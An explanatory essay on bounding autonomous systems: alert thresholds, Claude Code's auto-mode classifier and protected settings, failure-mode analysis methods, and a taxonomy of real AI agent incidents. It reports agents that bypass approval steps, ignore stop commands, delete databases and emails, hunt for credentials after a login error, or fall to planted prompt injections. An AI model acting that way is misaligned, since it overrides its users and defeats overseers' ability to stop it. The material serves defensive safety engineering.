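Let H be the point at which harm begins, and r the fastest rate at which the system can approach it. Suppose an alert goes off when the system reaches a limit L. While people notice the alert, decide what to do and act, the system can go further by r multiplied by the time they take. It stays short of harm only if L plus that distance is no more than H. The highest safe limit is therefore:

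L = H − r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose an agent that buys computing time can spend at most $50 a minute, and a bill of $10,000 would do real harm. Someone needs 20 minutes to notice the alert, 10 to decide and 2 to stop the agent. The agent could spend $1,600 in those 32 minutes, so the alert should go off at $8,400.

The rate in this rule has to be the fastest possible rate, not the usual one. If the agent normally spends $50 a minute but can spend $400 a minute in a burst, it could spend $12,800 before anyone stopped it. The rule then gives a negative limit, so no alert would be early enough. The limit is also negative if ten agents share the budget and each spends $50 a minute. The owner could cap the combined rate, or have software cut off spending at the limit without waiting for a person. An automatic cut-off that works within a second can be set very close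 to $10,000.

The time to act includes the time the system needs to reach a safe state after someone gives the order. According to the University of York, a driverless car may need a few tens of seconds to slow down and pull over, whereas a ship may have to keep operating for several days to get to port. The ship's operators need a limit that is reached days before the danger, or a different safe state, such as staying in place until help arrives.

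Limits on distance, like limits on money, must allow for the time it takes to enforce them. California's new rules let emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, and each company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers a mile in two minutes. To keep cars away from a spreading fire, an official should therefore draw the boundary well over a mile from the flames, because noticing the fire and sending the message also take time.

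The rule works only if somebody eventually notices the alert and harm approaches gradually. People sometimes miss an alert completely. And an agent that deletes the only copy of a database causes total harm in one step, so no early warning can leave a margin. People need to prohibit actions like that or require approval for them.

### Instructions and barriers

How well a bound holds depends on what enforces it. In Claude Code, the program that runs the model enforces the permission rules. Instructions in a user's message affect what the model tries to do, but Anthropic warns that they do not change what the program allows. Replit's code freeze was an instruction of this kind, and nothing enforced it.

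If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", meaning not to upload code to the shared server, auto mode's classifier will block matching actions even where its normal rules would allow them. But Anthropic does not store the request as a rule. The classifier rereads it from the conversation at every check, so the instruction can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation, as it sometimes does, by removing older messages. Anthropic recommends a written denial rule for anyone who wants a guarantee.

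*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares showing an agent the state of its task, instructing it, and using a barrier, which is software that refuses actions that do not fit the state. Information and instructions help only as far as the model follows them. A barrier works even when the model does not follow instructions, but it depends on an accurate record of the task. If the record is wrong, the barrier refuses correct actions. It can also do harm when the right action depends on a judgement that cannot be made from the record. Barriers are therefore best for checking clear-cut facts, such as whether a file is inside the project folder.

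The term "guardrails", which people in the AI industry often use for all of these limits, is misleading. Many AI guardrails are instructions or classifiers that work most of the time, whereas a road guardrail is a solid object that works even when the driver isn't paying attention. Guardrails are also a late defence, and it would be better to keep the system away from the danger in the first place.

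Safety engineers rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. The first choice is to remove the hazard, followed by replacing it with a lesser one, putting a barrier around it, relying on rules and training, and finally using protective equipment. For a coding agent, removing the hazard could mean giving the agent no password for the live database. A read-only copy is a lesser hazard, and a denial rule that the program enforces is a barrier. Instructions and approval prompts rank near the bottom because they depend on the agent's or the user's behaviour. Backups resemble protective equipment because they reduce the damage after everything else has failed.

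### Auto mode as a worked case

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these controls. Each action goes through a fixed order of checks:

1. The program applies the user's own permission rules, which can allow an action, deny it or require a prompt.
2. It lets through actions that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project folder, apart from a few exceptions.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, to the classifier, a second AI model.

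The early steps keep routine work fast, but they let ordinary edits happen without anyone checking them first. They also leave the classifier to assess the actions most likely to do damage.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Removing the file contents protects the classifier from hostile instructions hidden in them. But this also means the classifier lacks some relevant facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

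Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, instead uses a classifier that can open files before it decides whether to block an action (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*). It can do this because a command that runs a script may be safe or dangerous depending on what the script contains. Opening files gives the classifier better evidence but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. The system therefore rarely bothers people, but these figures don't show whether it blocks the right actions.

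By default, auto mode's classifier treats as trusted only the project folder and the remote copies of the project that the user had set up before the session. Organisations can add their own servers, storage and web domains by describing them in ordinary sentences. If they add nothing, the classifier may treat a company's own storage as external and block routine work.

Anthropic sorts the classifier's rules into an order of precedence:

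- Hard denials always apply. The built-in one covers sending private data outside the trusted environment.
- Other block rules cover destructive or risky actions, such as mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems and switching off security checks.
- Exceptions override those other block rules for specified harmless cases, such as installing software that the project already lists.
- A user's explicit request can also override them, if it describes the exact action the agent is about to take.

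Organisations might not expect that, under this order, an individual developer can add exceptions that override the organisation's ordinary block rules. An organisation that wants a firm boundary has to use a hard denial or, more securely, a denial rule that the program applies before the classifier evaluates the action.

When the classifier blocks something, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the program goes back to asking the user for approval. Users cannot change these limits. An agent that keeps trying to get past one obstacle soon reaches 3 in a row. The session limit is for an agent that mixes blocked actions with harmless ones, which may never be blocked 3 times in a row but will eventually reach 20.

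The counts measure how often actions are blocked, not how dangerous they are, so one attempt to erase a company's storage adds as much to the total as one mistaken block of a harmless command. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so many of these escalations will come from that gap rather than from a misbehaving agent. The user then has to tell the two apart through the same kind of prompt as in Anthropic's test, where most paid testers approved a dangerous command.

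There may be nobody there to answer. Anthropic originally ended an unattended run when it reached either count. Under the current rules, the program refuses the blocked action and the agent continues its other work. For a few especially destructive deletions, such as erasing the user's home folder, the program prompts a user at a terminal and treats no reply within two minutes as a refusal, which is a sensible default because an absent person cannot have agreed.

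### What did the user authorise?

In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and it can exist on the user's computer, a server shared with colleagues, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

The user did not specify how old a branch had to be to count as "old", or whether to include branches on the server. They may have meant only the local branches. Deleting branches was clearly related to the user's goal, but that doesn't mean the user had authorised this deletion. Auto mode would block it because the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible. Its classifier generally treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

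Even with that principle, in most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who told the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to it overwriting the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

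The current rules require more specific permission from the user. "You can force-push" does not permit the agent to overwrite shared history, because the user must also name the branch. The permission then covers one action, unless the user says it continues. This returns some work to the user, but sending an extra message is much less trouble than losing a colleague's branch.

More precise rules can reduce the problem without removing it. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on policies for AI agents, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". If the rules only list permitted tools, an agent allowed to view transactions and send money could pay a stranger. *Sapien* proposes rules that depend on what the agent has already seen, so that it can pay only a sender, and only an amount, that appears in last week's transactions. But no such rule can determine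 whether an email faithfully summarises a document, because that depends on what the text means.

Gomes and McPeak test for a vague bound by giving the classifier the same case many times and looking for mixed results, such as six approvals and four blocks. Mixed results usually meant that the policy or the instructions were unclear. The test is easy to run, but it does not catch a classifier that is consistently wrong.

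### How bounds fail

Users often remove bounds themselves. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had done so by approving broad classes of commands in advance. According to Anthropic, 5% of active users had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had one that allowed any command to a general-purpose interpreter, such as Python. The second kind of rule is practically as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or start any other program. The share of users with a rule for shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and 62% had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

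Most of these users probably just wanted to stop an annoying prompt and did not mean to authorise everything, but the rule stayed in force. Auto mode partly fixes this by ignoring the broadest rules while it is on. It still applies narrow ones, so an approved command can do harm if the agent runs it with an unexpected option.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a check that looks at one action at a time can approve every step and still let the agent break the overall policy. A running total would catch the 100 small purchases, but other cases are harder because somebody has to work out which combinations of actions matter before setting a rule about them.

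A system also cannot stay within a bound that it cannot recognise. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after more than a dozen incidents in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026). The recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible causes. The car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

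When a system cannot detect a danger reliably, people can bound it by something cruder that it can detect. For such a car, "stay off freeways" is a much stronger bound than "stay out of construction zones". It forbids far more than necessary, but the car only has to identify which road it is on. Waymo's first response was to restrict freeway driving. Its interim remedy in an earlier recall over flooded roads was similar: it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps (NHTSA, 2026).

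Software agents can also break rules because they lack relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines violations of an organisation's rules that an agent could not detect from anything it has seen. For example, an agent might share a confidential document with a contractor because the file system returned the text but not its confidential status. A better-behaved model would make the same mistake. The paper proposes a separate checker with access to the organisation's records, which works only if those records are accurate.

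Some systems can change their own bounds. Claude Code can edit files, and its permission settings are stored in files. Anthropic therefore keeps a list of protected locations, including the agent's own settings and the scripts that run whenever a user opens a terminal. A harmless-looking edit to one of those scripts could add a command that runs later, outside the agent's checks. Users cannot approve edits to protected locations in advance with a written permission rule, and in auto mode the classifier reviews these edits even when they are inside the project folder. The classifier also ignores any auto mode rules in the project's own settings files. Otherwise, someone could publish a project whose settings allowed harmful actions, and everyone who downloaded it would get those settings too.

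These protections are software running on the same machine as the agent, and a user can switch many of them off. A bound enforced where the agent has no access, such as a spending cap at the bank or a server that blocks deletions, does not depend on the agent's settings.

### When to widen a bound, and when to narrow it

The usual reason for widening a bound is a long record without failures. The longer the record, the lower the failure rate it can support. If a system fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

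If an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At a rate just under that limit, an agent that does the task 1,000 times a day would still fail almost once a day on average. Getting the limit down to 1 in a million would take about three million clean runs. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

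California requires developers of ordinary-sized driverless cars to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, and another 50,000 without one, before they apply to run a commercial service. If each mile is treated as an independent trial, completing 50,000 miles without a particular kind of failure suggests that it occurs less than about once every 16,700 miles. That limit is far too weak to rule out rare but deadly failures. California also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and its operation are safe, and developers must rely on it to show much of what the test miles can't.

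The calculation depends on three conditions that are easy to break. The runs must be independent, because 3,000 repetitions of nearly the same task may provide little more evidence than one. They must also resemble the future use, since miles driven on dry city streets are little evidence of how a car will handle a closed freeway ramp at night. And the system must stay the same. A new model may well be safer than the old one, but the old model's record is not evidence of that. Whenever an acting model or the model checking it changes, Ghanem asks organisations to measure again whether the checking model tends to miss the acting model's flaws.

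A changed bound can make old tests misleading too. When Cursor redefined which behaviour its classifier should block, its engineers had to relabel their test cases because the old labels reflected the old policy.

Waymo's freeway service shows how hard it is to know when a problem is fixed. The company began opening freeways to the public in November 2025, paused in May 2026 because of construction zones, and resumed on July 29, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). That November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. California barred Waymo from its freeways from November 11 (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026), and Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. It issued two further recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual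 traffic control (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026).

The repair after the May incidents had changed the software, so the miles driven before it were not evidence that the new version was safe. That evidence could come only from driving the new version near closed lanes, and closures are a small part of all freeway driving. The rule of three should therefore use the number of closures the cars had met since the repair rather than total miles.

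Narrowing a bound needs much less evidence than widening one, because an unnecessary restriction reduces service for a while, but waiting for proof may get someone hurt. After a handful of incidents, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways until the company demonstrates an effective fix.

Ghanem would have a person make every change to an envelope and would record who approved each widening. If the record also lists the evidence, the software version and the conditions at the time, whoever reviews the bound later can see when the reasons for widening it no longer apply.

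## How failure modes are specified in advance

A system can stay within its bounds and still go wrong. For example, an agent allowed to refund up to $50 can refund the wrong customer. People therefore also describe specific failures in advance, so that they can design a warning and a response for each. In the oldest common method, they go through the steps or parts of a system and work out how each could fail. They can also use a newer method, starting with unwanted outcomes and identifying the commands that could cause them.

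### Failure mode and effects analysis

*Failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA, is a team exercise. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study in a children's hospital, describes roughly these steps:

1. Choose a process and form a team whose members know different parts of it.
2. Map the process step by step.
3. List the ways each step could fail, with the causes and effects of each.
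4. Rate each failure mode for severity, for occurrence (how likely it is) and for detection. The usual scale runs from 1 to 10, and a 10 for detection means that the failure is very hard to detect.
5. Multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number.
6. Decide on corrective actions.

Suppose a team analyses an AI agent that issues refunds for an online shop. The agent might delete the payment records, which the team rates 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection. It might also send customers the same confirmation twice, rated 3, 4 and 5. Multiplying the ratings gives both failures a risk number of 60, though only the first could ruin the shop.

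Real analyses can also rank a less severe failure above a more severe one. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a British radiotherapy team gave 400 points (5 × 8 × 10) to coaching a patient's breathing when it wasn't needed, but only 360 (9 × 4 × 10) to overriding a failed dose check, despite its higher severity (9 versus 5). Multiplying the ratings treats them as measurements, but they are only ranks, and a severity of 10 is not simply twice as bad as a 5.

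The car industry, a heavy user of FMEA, has dropped the risk priority number. AIAG (2008), a manual from the US industry's standards group, suggested not using it as the main measure of risk. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* reports that a joint US and German handbook replaced it in 2019 with a table that rates each failure as high, medium or low priority. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest.

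A better table doesn't help if the ratings are poor. Members of the radiotherapy team gave scores that differed by more than 5 points on at least one scale for 17 of the 34 failure modes they first considered. They agreed on the final scores in a meeting, but that doesn't necessarily make the scores accurate.

Missing entries are a worse problem, because nobody rates a failure that isn't on the list. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* checked analyses by two hospital groups of the use of two antibiotics. Neither group had listed omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often in the hospital trust's own incident database. They would have found it if they had read the database first. The groups' scores also did not correlate significantly with the incident data, but this is weaker evidence against them because staff don't report every incident.

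FMEA also takes time that people may not have. Staff in the children's hospital study proposed 19 analyses over six months and completed 8. Lack of time stopped 7 of the other 11.

### Unsafe commands

A method that looks for failing parts can miss an accident in which every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected a landing. Unfolding the legs produced a false signal, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as expected and the software met its requirements, but nobody had accounted for the false signal when writing those requirements.

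System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a four-step method for finding how accidents could happen. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. They then draw a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Next, they ask when each command would be unsafe. Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could come about and how a safe command could fail to take effect.

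A command can be unsafe in four ways. It may be missing when needed, do harm when given, come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or continue too long. The table applies all four to the refund agent and to the person who supervises it. The hazards are that the shop pays money it doesn't owe (H1) and that a customer waits too long for a refund they are owed (H2).

| Kind of unsafe command | Agent: pay refunds | Supervisor: pause refunds |
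|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not refund a customer who returned the goods (H2) | Does not pause refunds while the agent is paying fake claims (H1) |
| Wrongly given | Refunds a customer who made up the damage (H1) | Pauses refunds when a faulty product has caused a rise in honest claims (H2) |
| Wrongly timed | Pays for a return before the warehouse has the goods (H1) | Pauses refunds after most of the money has gone (H1) |
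| Wrong duration | Keeps automatic refunds for a recalled product open after the recall ends (H1), or closes them early (H2) | Lifts the pause before anyone has fixed the fault (H1), or leaves it on all weekend (H2) |

A single payment has no duration, so the agent's last entry uses a standing offer of refunds. If "pause" and "resume" are separate commands, lifting the pause too soon is classed as giving the "resume" command too early, but the analysis still covers the mistake.

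The supervisor's column is more useful here because it covers how human intervention can itself go wrong. A supervisor may fail to stop refunds during a fraud for several reasons. The supervisor may believe that a faulty product explains the rise in claims, perhaps because the screen shows how many refunds the agent paid but not why. The written procedure may not include an instruction to pause anything. Leveson and Thomas give a similar example in which an aircraft's crew leave a faulty brake controller on because their procedures don't include switching it off after a fault warning. Or the supervisor may press "pause" and the payments already in the queue go out anyway. Each problem needs a different fix, and retraining the supervisor would solve only some of them.

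Analysts can turn each unsafe command into a requirement by reversing it. For example, if the shop's agent is paying fake claims, the supervisor must pause refunds within an hour. The supervisor can't do that without some sign that the claims might be fake, so the shop's screen must display one.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four kinds of unsafe command are provably complete, but this completeness doesn't extend to the circumstances in which a command is unsafe. An analyst still has to think of fake damage claims to put them in the table. The handbook also reports that in every comparison, STPA found everything older methods found, plus many more causes, at a lower cost. This may be right, but the report comes from the method's developers.

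STPA is a worst-case analysis and does not estimate how likely each unsafe command is, so a team that identifies a hundred of them needs another way to decide which to address first. An FMEA-style ranking by severity is one reasonable choice.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA to AI systems, since an AI model can behave exactly as trained and still create a hazard. The paper does not address alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals people intended, and does not fully cover systems with several agents. If the refund agent pursued a goal of its own, analysts using STPA would still list the harmful payments, but the method would not explain or remove the goal.

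### How AI agents are known to fail

Analysts can identify some failure modes from past incidents. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 failure modes. They searched two public databases holding 3,754 records, checked 950 candidates against news reports, and kept cases in which a deployed agent caused harm through its interaction with people. Two researchers wrote descriptions of 200 incidents, grouped similar ones, and revised the groups more than 16 times. They then coded 139 incidents independently and mostly agreed.

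An incident could fall under several failure modes. The agent took the lead in "high autonomy" incidents, while a person took part at each step in the rest.

| Failure mode | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **While the agent works** | | |
| People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| People can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| People can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
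| People can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
| **When something goes wrong** | | |
| Nobody notices the error before it spreads | 152 | 38 |
| People see the failure but have no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over control fails | 42 | 17 |
| People can't undo or repair the harm | 42 | 20 |
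| **Over time** | | |
| The agent's behaviour drifts from its role | 56 | 13 |
| Old permissions extend to new activities | 44 | 28 |
| People become too dependent on the agent | 54 | 5 |

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms. At low autonomy, a failed attempt to stop an agent might mean a chatbot kept making sexual advances after the user objected. At high autonomy, an agent began deleting a Meta director's emails and ignored repeated commands to stop. She had to reach her computer to end the program, and by then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages. In another case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for any supervisor to react.

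More autonomous agents can also get around an approval step. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's permissions and bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. This risk would have appeared covered in a failure analysis that recorded only "two people must approve".

Wang and colleagues stress that the counts do not show how common each failure is in use, because journalists report some failures more than others. The search also missed some relevant records, probably around 230, as a sample of 280 that it had passed over contained 23. All 23 fitted the existing modes, so the list of modes seems more reliable than the counts. The comparison between levels of autonomy is weaker, since most high-autonomy incidents are recent and involve different products. "High autonomy" also covers both users who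 approve a plan beforehand and users who only see a summary afterwards, and only the first group could have prevented a failure.

Anthropic sorts failures by cause instead. Anthropic lists four reasons why a coding agent might take a dangerous action:

- It is overeager. One agent met a login error and, without asking, searched through configuration files for other credentials it could use.
- It makes an honest mistake, such as believing that a shared resource is only for testing.
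- Someone has planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection.
- It is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote when it introduced auto mode that it did not see this in practice.

The cause of a failure matters most after the agent has been stopped, because different causes need different fixes. Better labels on shared resources might prevent another honest mistake, but they would not protect against planted instructions. An overeager agent is hard to spot because its actions look like sensible problem-solving taken too far.

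Neither list shows where in a particular system a failure between a person and a machine could begin. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for finding those places at the design stage. Analysts draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side and mark every point where information passes between them. They ask a standard set of questions about each point, adapt the answers to the system, and trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. The questions cover both the machine, such as whether a small change in its input greatly changes its output, and the person, who may use the output as intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it.

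The paper's example is an invented AI system that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. One possible failure is a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time. Tracing this failure forwards shows that the controller may start ignoring the system, or may follow it without understanding it. Tracing it backwards leads to causes such as unusual data or a landing order that keeps changing. A designer could make the order change less often by having the system hold its recommendation until conditions change by a set amount. The method is sensible, but the paper only illustrates it and does not test whether it finds failures that other methods miss.

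### What a usable entry contains

A list of failure modes helps designers, but someone handling a failure needs to know how to respond. Recent versions of FMEA include some of this information. According to PTC, an engineering software company, the newer car industry handbook has a supplement that covers monitoring and the system's response. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that links each failure mode to its typical causes, observable signals and controls.

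A failure-mode entry for an autonomous system needs at least five things: an observable sign, an automatic response, a person to call, the time available and a safe end state. The following entry for the refund agent uses invented figures. When cheap goods arrive damaged, the shop lets the agent refund the customer without asking for the goods back.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | The agent pays many fake damage claims |
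| Hazard | The shop pays money it does not owe |
| Possible causes | Organised fraud with faked photos; hidden instructions in customers' messages; an update that makes the agent too generous |
| Observable sign | The payment service records $2,000 of damage refunds within an hour (the busiest normal hour is $400) |
| Automatic response | The payment service stops paying damage refunds and puts new claims in a queue; other refunds continue |
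| Person to call | The payments supervisor on duty; after 10 minutes without a reply, the finance manager |
| Time available | If the automatic stop fails, 60 minutes; if it works, 24 hours |
| First check | Are the claims about one product or many? One suggests a faulty batch, and many suggest fraud |
| Safe end state | No damage refunds are going out, the queue holds every unpaid claim, and customers know about the delay |
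| Before restarting | The supervisor has found the cause, and a second person has checked a sample of claims |

The agent can pay at most $100 a minute, and the owner has decided that a loss of $8,000 is unacceptable. If the stop fails at $2,000, losses can reach that limit in another hour. If the stop works, the shop loses no more money, but after a day honest customers start to wait longer than the shop promised. A supervisor who knows whether the stop worked can decide whether to hurry.

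The warning sign comes from the payment service because an agent that has been fooled will report that all is well. The $2,000 threshold balances catching fraud early against disturbing the supervisor when the afternoon is merely busy. The automatic response also should not depend on the part that failed. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose ventilation system was designed to remove smoke if a battery malfunctioned. The malfunction also cut the system's power, so it couldn't direct the smoke away from the cabin.

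Stopping a system can leave payments half made and customers uninformed, so "stop" doesn't fully specify the end state, though teams may be tempted to assume it does. If they leave the end state out, people have to invent a recovery under pressure, as engineers did in a cloud failure for which they had no recovery procedure.

### Combinations nobody thought of

Even a good list describes failures mostly one at a time. Twenty failure modes make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so no team can write an entry for each. Some combinations also cause trouble when no single part has failed. In Washington state, a car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as cars do on a ferry. The rental cars all disabled themselves on board, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

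An FMEA of the car would probably have missed this because the device worked as designed. STPA at least has analysts ask when disabling a car would be harmful, but they would still have had to think of a ferry, which is easier after the accident.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe a basic limit of AI in power grids and other infrastructure, where one failure can spread through connected systems. They argue that AI can handle the kinds of variation represented in its data but may act unpredictably in a situation with no precedent, so people should set the goals and limits and keep control of such crises. They acknowledge that stress and too much information also impair human judgement, so human control is only a partial solution.

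### Wrong specifications and shared blind spots

A second check helps only if it catches failures that the first one misses. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

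Many of the shared failures occurred where the specification was hard or ambiguous. In such cases, adding more programs or checkers may repeat the same misunderstanding. If the specification is clear but wrong, even a perfect checker will approve a program that does the wrong thing. Ghanem argues that only those the system is meant to serve can decide what it should do.

Using several programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Ghanem reports that a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently.

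Ghanem proposes a measure of shared blind spots called the *coincident-failure ratio*. It compares how often a checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from another source:

ratio = miss rate on the builder's flaws ÷ miss rate on independently planted flaws

Suppose one AI model writes code and another checks it. The checker misses 10 of 100 flaws that engineers planted, and 30 of 100 known flaws that the first model made. The ratio of the two miss rates is 30% ÷ 10%, or 3. If the first model makes 500 flawed changes a year, about 150 will get through, not the 50 expected from the test on planted flaws. A ratio of 1 would mean that the checker is equally good at finding both kinds of flaw, and a ratio below 1 that it is better at finding the first model's.

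The ratio can exceed 1 even without a shared blind spot if the planted flaws are easier to find than the builder's. Engineers can reduce this problem by planting flaws that are about as hard to find. The ratio can also be too low, because testers can count only known flaws, and the worst shared blind spots are those that nobody has found. Ghanem expects shared blind spots to affect AI models that build, defend and test the same software, but nobody has yet measured them across all three roles.

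If a team asks an AI model to list the ways in which an agent built on that model could fail, the list could be long and still omit the kinds of failure the model tends to miss. Ordinary software tests, incident records and people who have not yet seen the list are better sources for a second check. Reviewers who read the list first may adopt its assumptions.

### Naming outcomes instead of causes

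Defenders of failure analysis can reply that people need to name every unacceptable outcome but don't need to foresee every cause. Leveson and Thomas define hazards without naming their causes and recommend listing only about seven to ten. For example, the hazard "the shop pays money it does not owe" covers fraud, software bugs and causes nobody has imagined. A daily cap on refunds limits the loss whatever the cause. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its four causes, since the immediate defence against each is to block the dangerous action.

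This reply is largely right and is the best reason to start with outcomes. It works less well when a single step causes the harm, as when an agent emails a customer's medical details to a stranger. Responding may also require knowing the cause. The refund cap limits the loss from a fraud, but it also blocks refunds to honest customers during a product recall, and someone must work out which is happening before lifting it.

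A list of ten outcomes is much easier to check than a list of a thousand causes, but it can still be incomplete. People tend to list harms to themselves and their customers. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place. That member had no connection with the agent or its user. An analysis limited to what the user could lose would have missed this harm, so the list should also include harms to people who never chose to use the system.

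## How a system recovers by itself, and when it cannot

No list of failures is complete, so engineers want systems that return to normal whatever has gone wrong. Computer scientists have defined this property precisely and found simple systems that have it. Most real systems can recover only from some states. In any other state, they stay broken or get worse until a person steps in.

### Recovery from any state

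Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, gave the strict definition of self-stabilisation in a two-page paper, *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (1974). He called a system's acceptable states "legitimate". A self-stabilising system meets two conditions:

- From any starting state, it reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of steps, whatever order its parts act in.
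- Once it is in a legitimate state, every step it can take leads to another legitimate state.

Dijkstra's simplest example is a ring of machines that take turns, for instance to use a shared resource. Each machine holds a number and can read only that number and its left-hand neighbour's. One machine, A, may move when the two numbers are equal. It moves by adding 1 to its own number, going back to 0 after the highest number. Every other machine may move when the two numbers differ, and it moves by copying its neighbour's number. The ring is in a legitimate state when exactly one machine may move.

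Suppose machines A, B and C use the numbers 0 to 3, and an error leaves them holding 2, 0 and 2. A's left-hand neighbour is C, so all three may move, which is an illegitimate state. If B moves, it copies A's number, so all three hold 2 and only A may move. From then on, the turn passes around the ring correctly. If A or C moves instead, the ring still reaches a legitimate state after at most one more move.

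The ring repairs itself even though no machine can detect whether the whole ring is in order and nobody described the error beforehand. In the earlier designs that Dijkstra knew, a system that got into an illegitimate state usually stayed there forever.

The guarantee covers wrong numbers but not a machine that stops following its rule, and it assumes that no new disturbance arrives before the ring has recovered. Recovery is guaranteed in a finite number of steps, but that may not be soon enough for a system such as an aircraft heading for the ground, which must recover before it crashes.

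### Recovery from some states

A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour has not yet hit anything, but it can no longer brake in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to distinguish the states that break no safety rule from the smaller set in which the system can also keep to the rule in future. For a system with an automatic fallback (a simpler, trusted behaviour it can switch to), this smaller set is the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still bring the system back to safety.

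For a car whose fallback is to brake, the calculation is short. If the car is travelling at speed v, is a distance d from the wall and can slow down at a rate a, it can stop in time only if:

v² ≤ 2ad

A car whose brakes slow it by 8 metres a second every second needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour), and 56 metres to stop from 30 metres a second. If a wet road halves the braking, the car needs 50 metres to stop from the lower speed. The recoverable set therefore depends on the fallback and the conditions, and a fixed rule such as "stay 30 metres from walls" would be too strict for a slow car and too lax for a fast one.

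### Switching to a fallback in time

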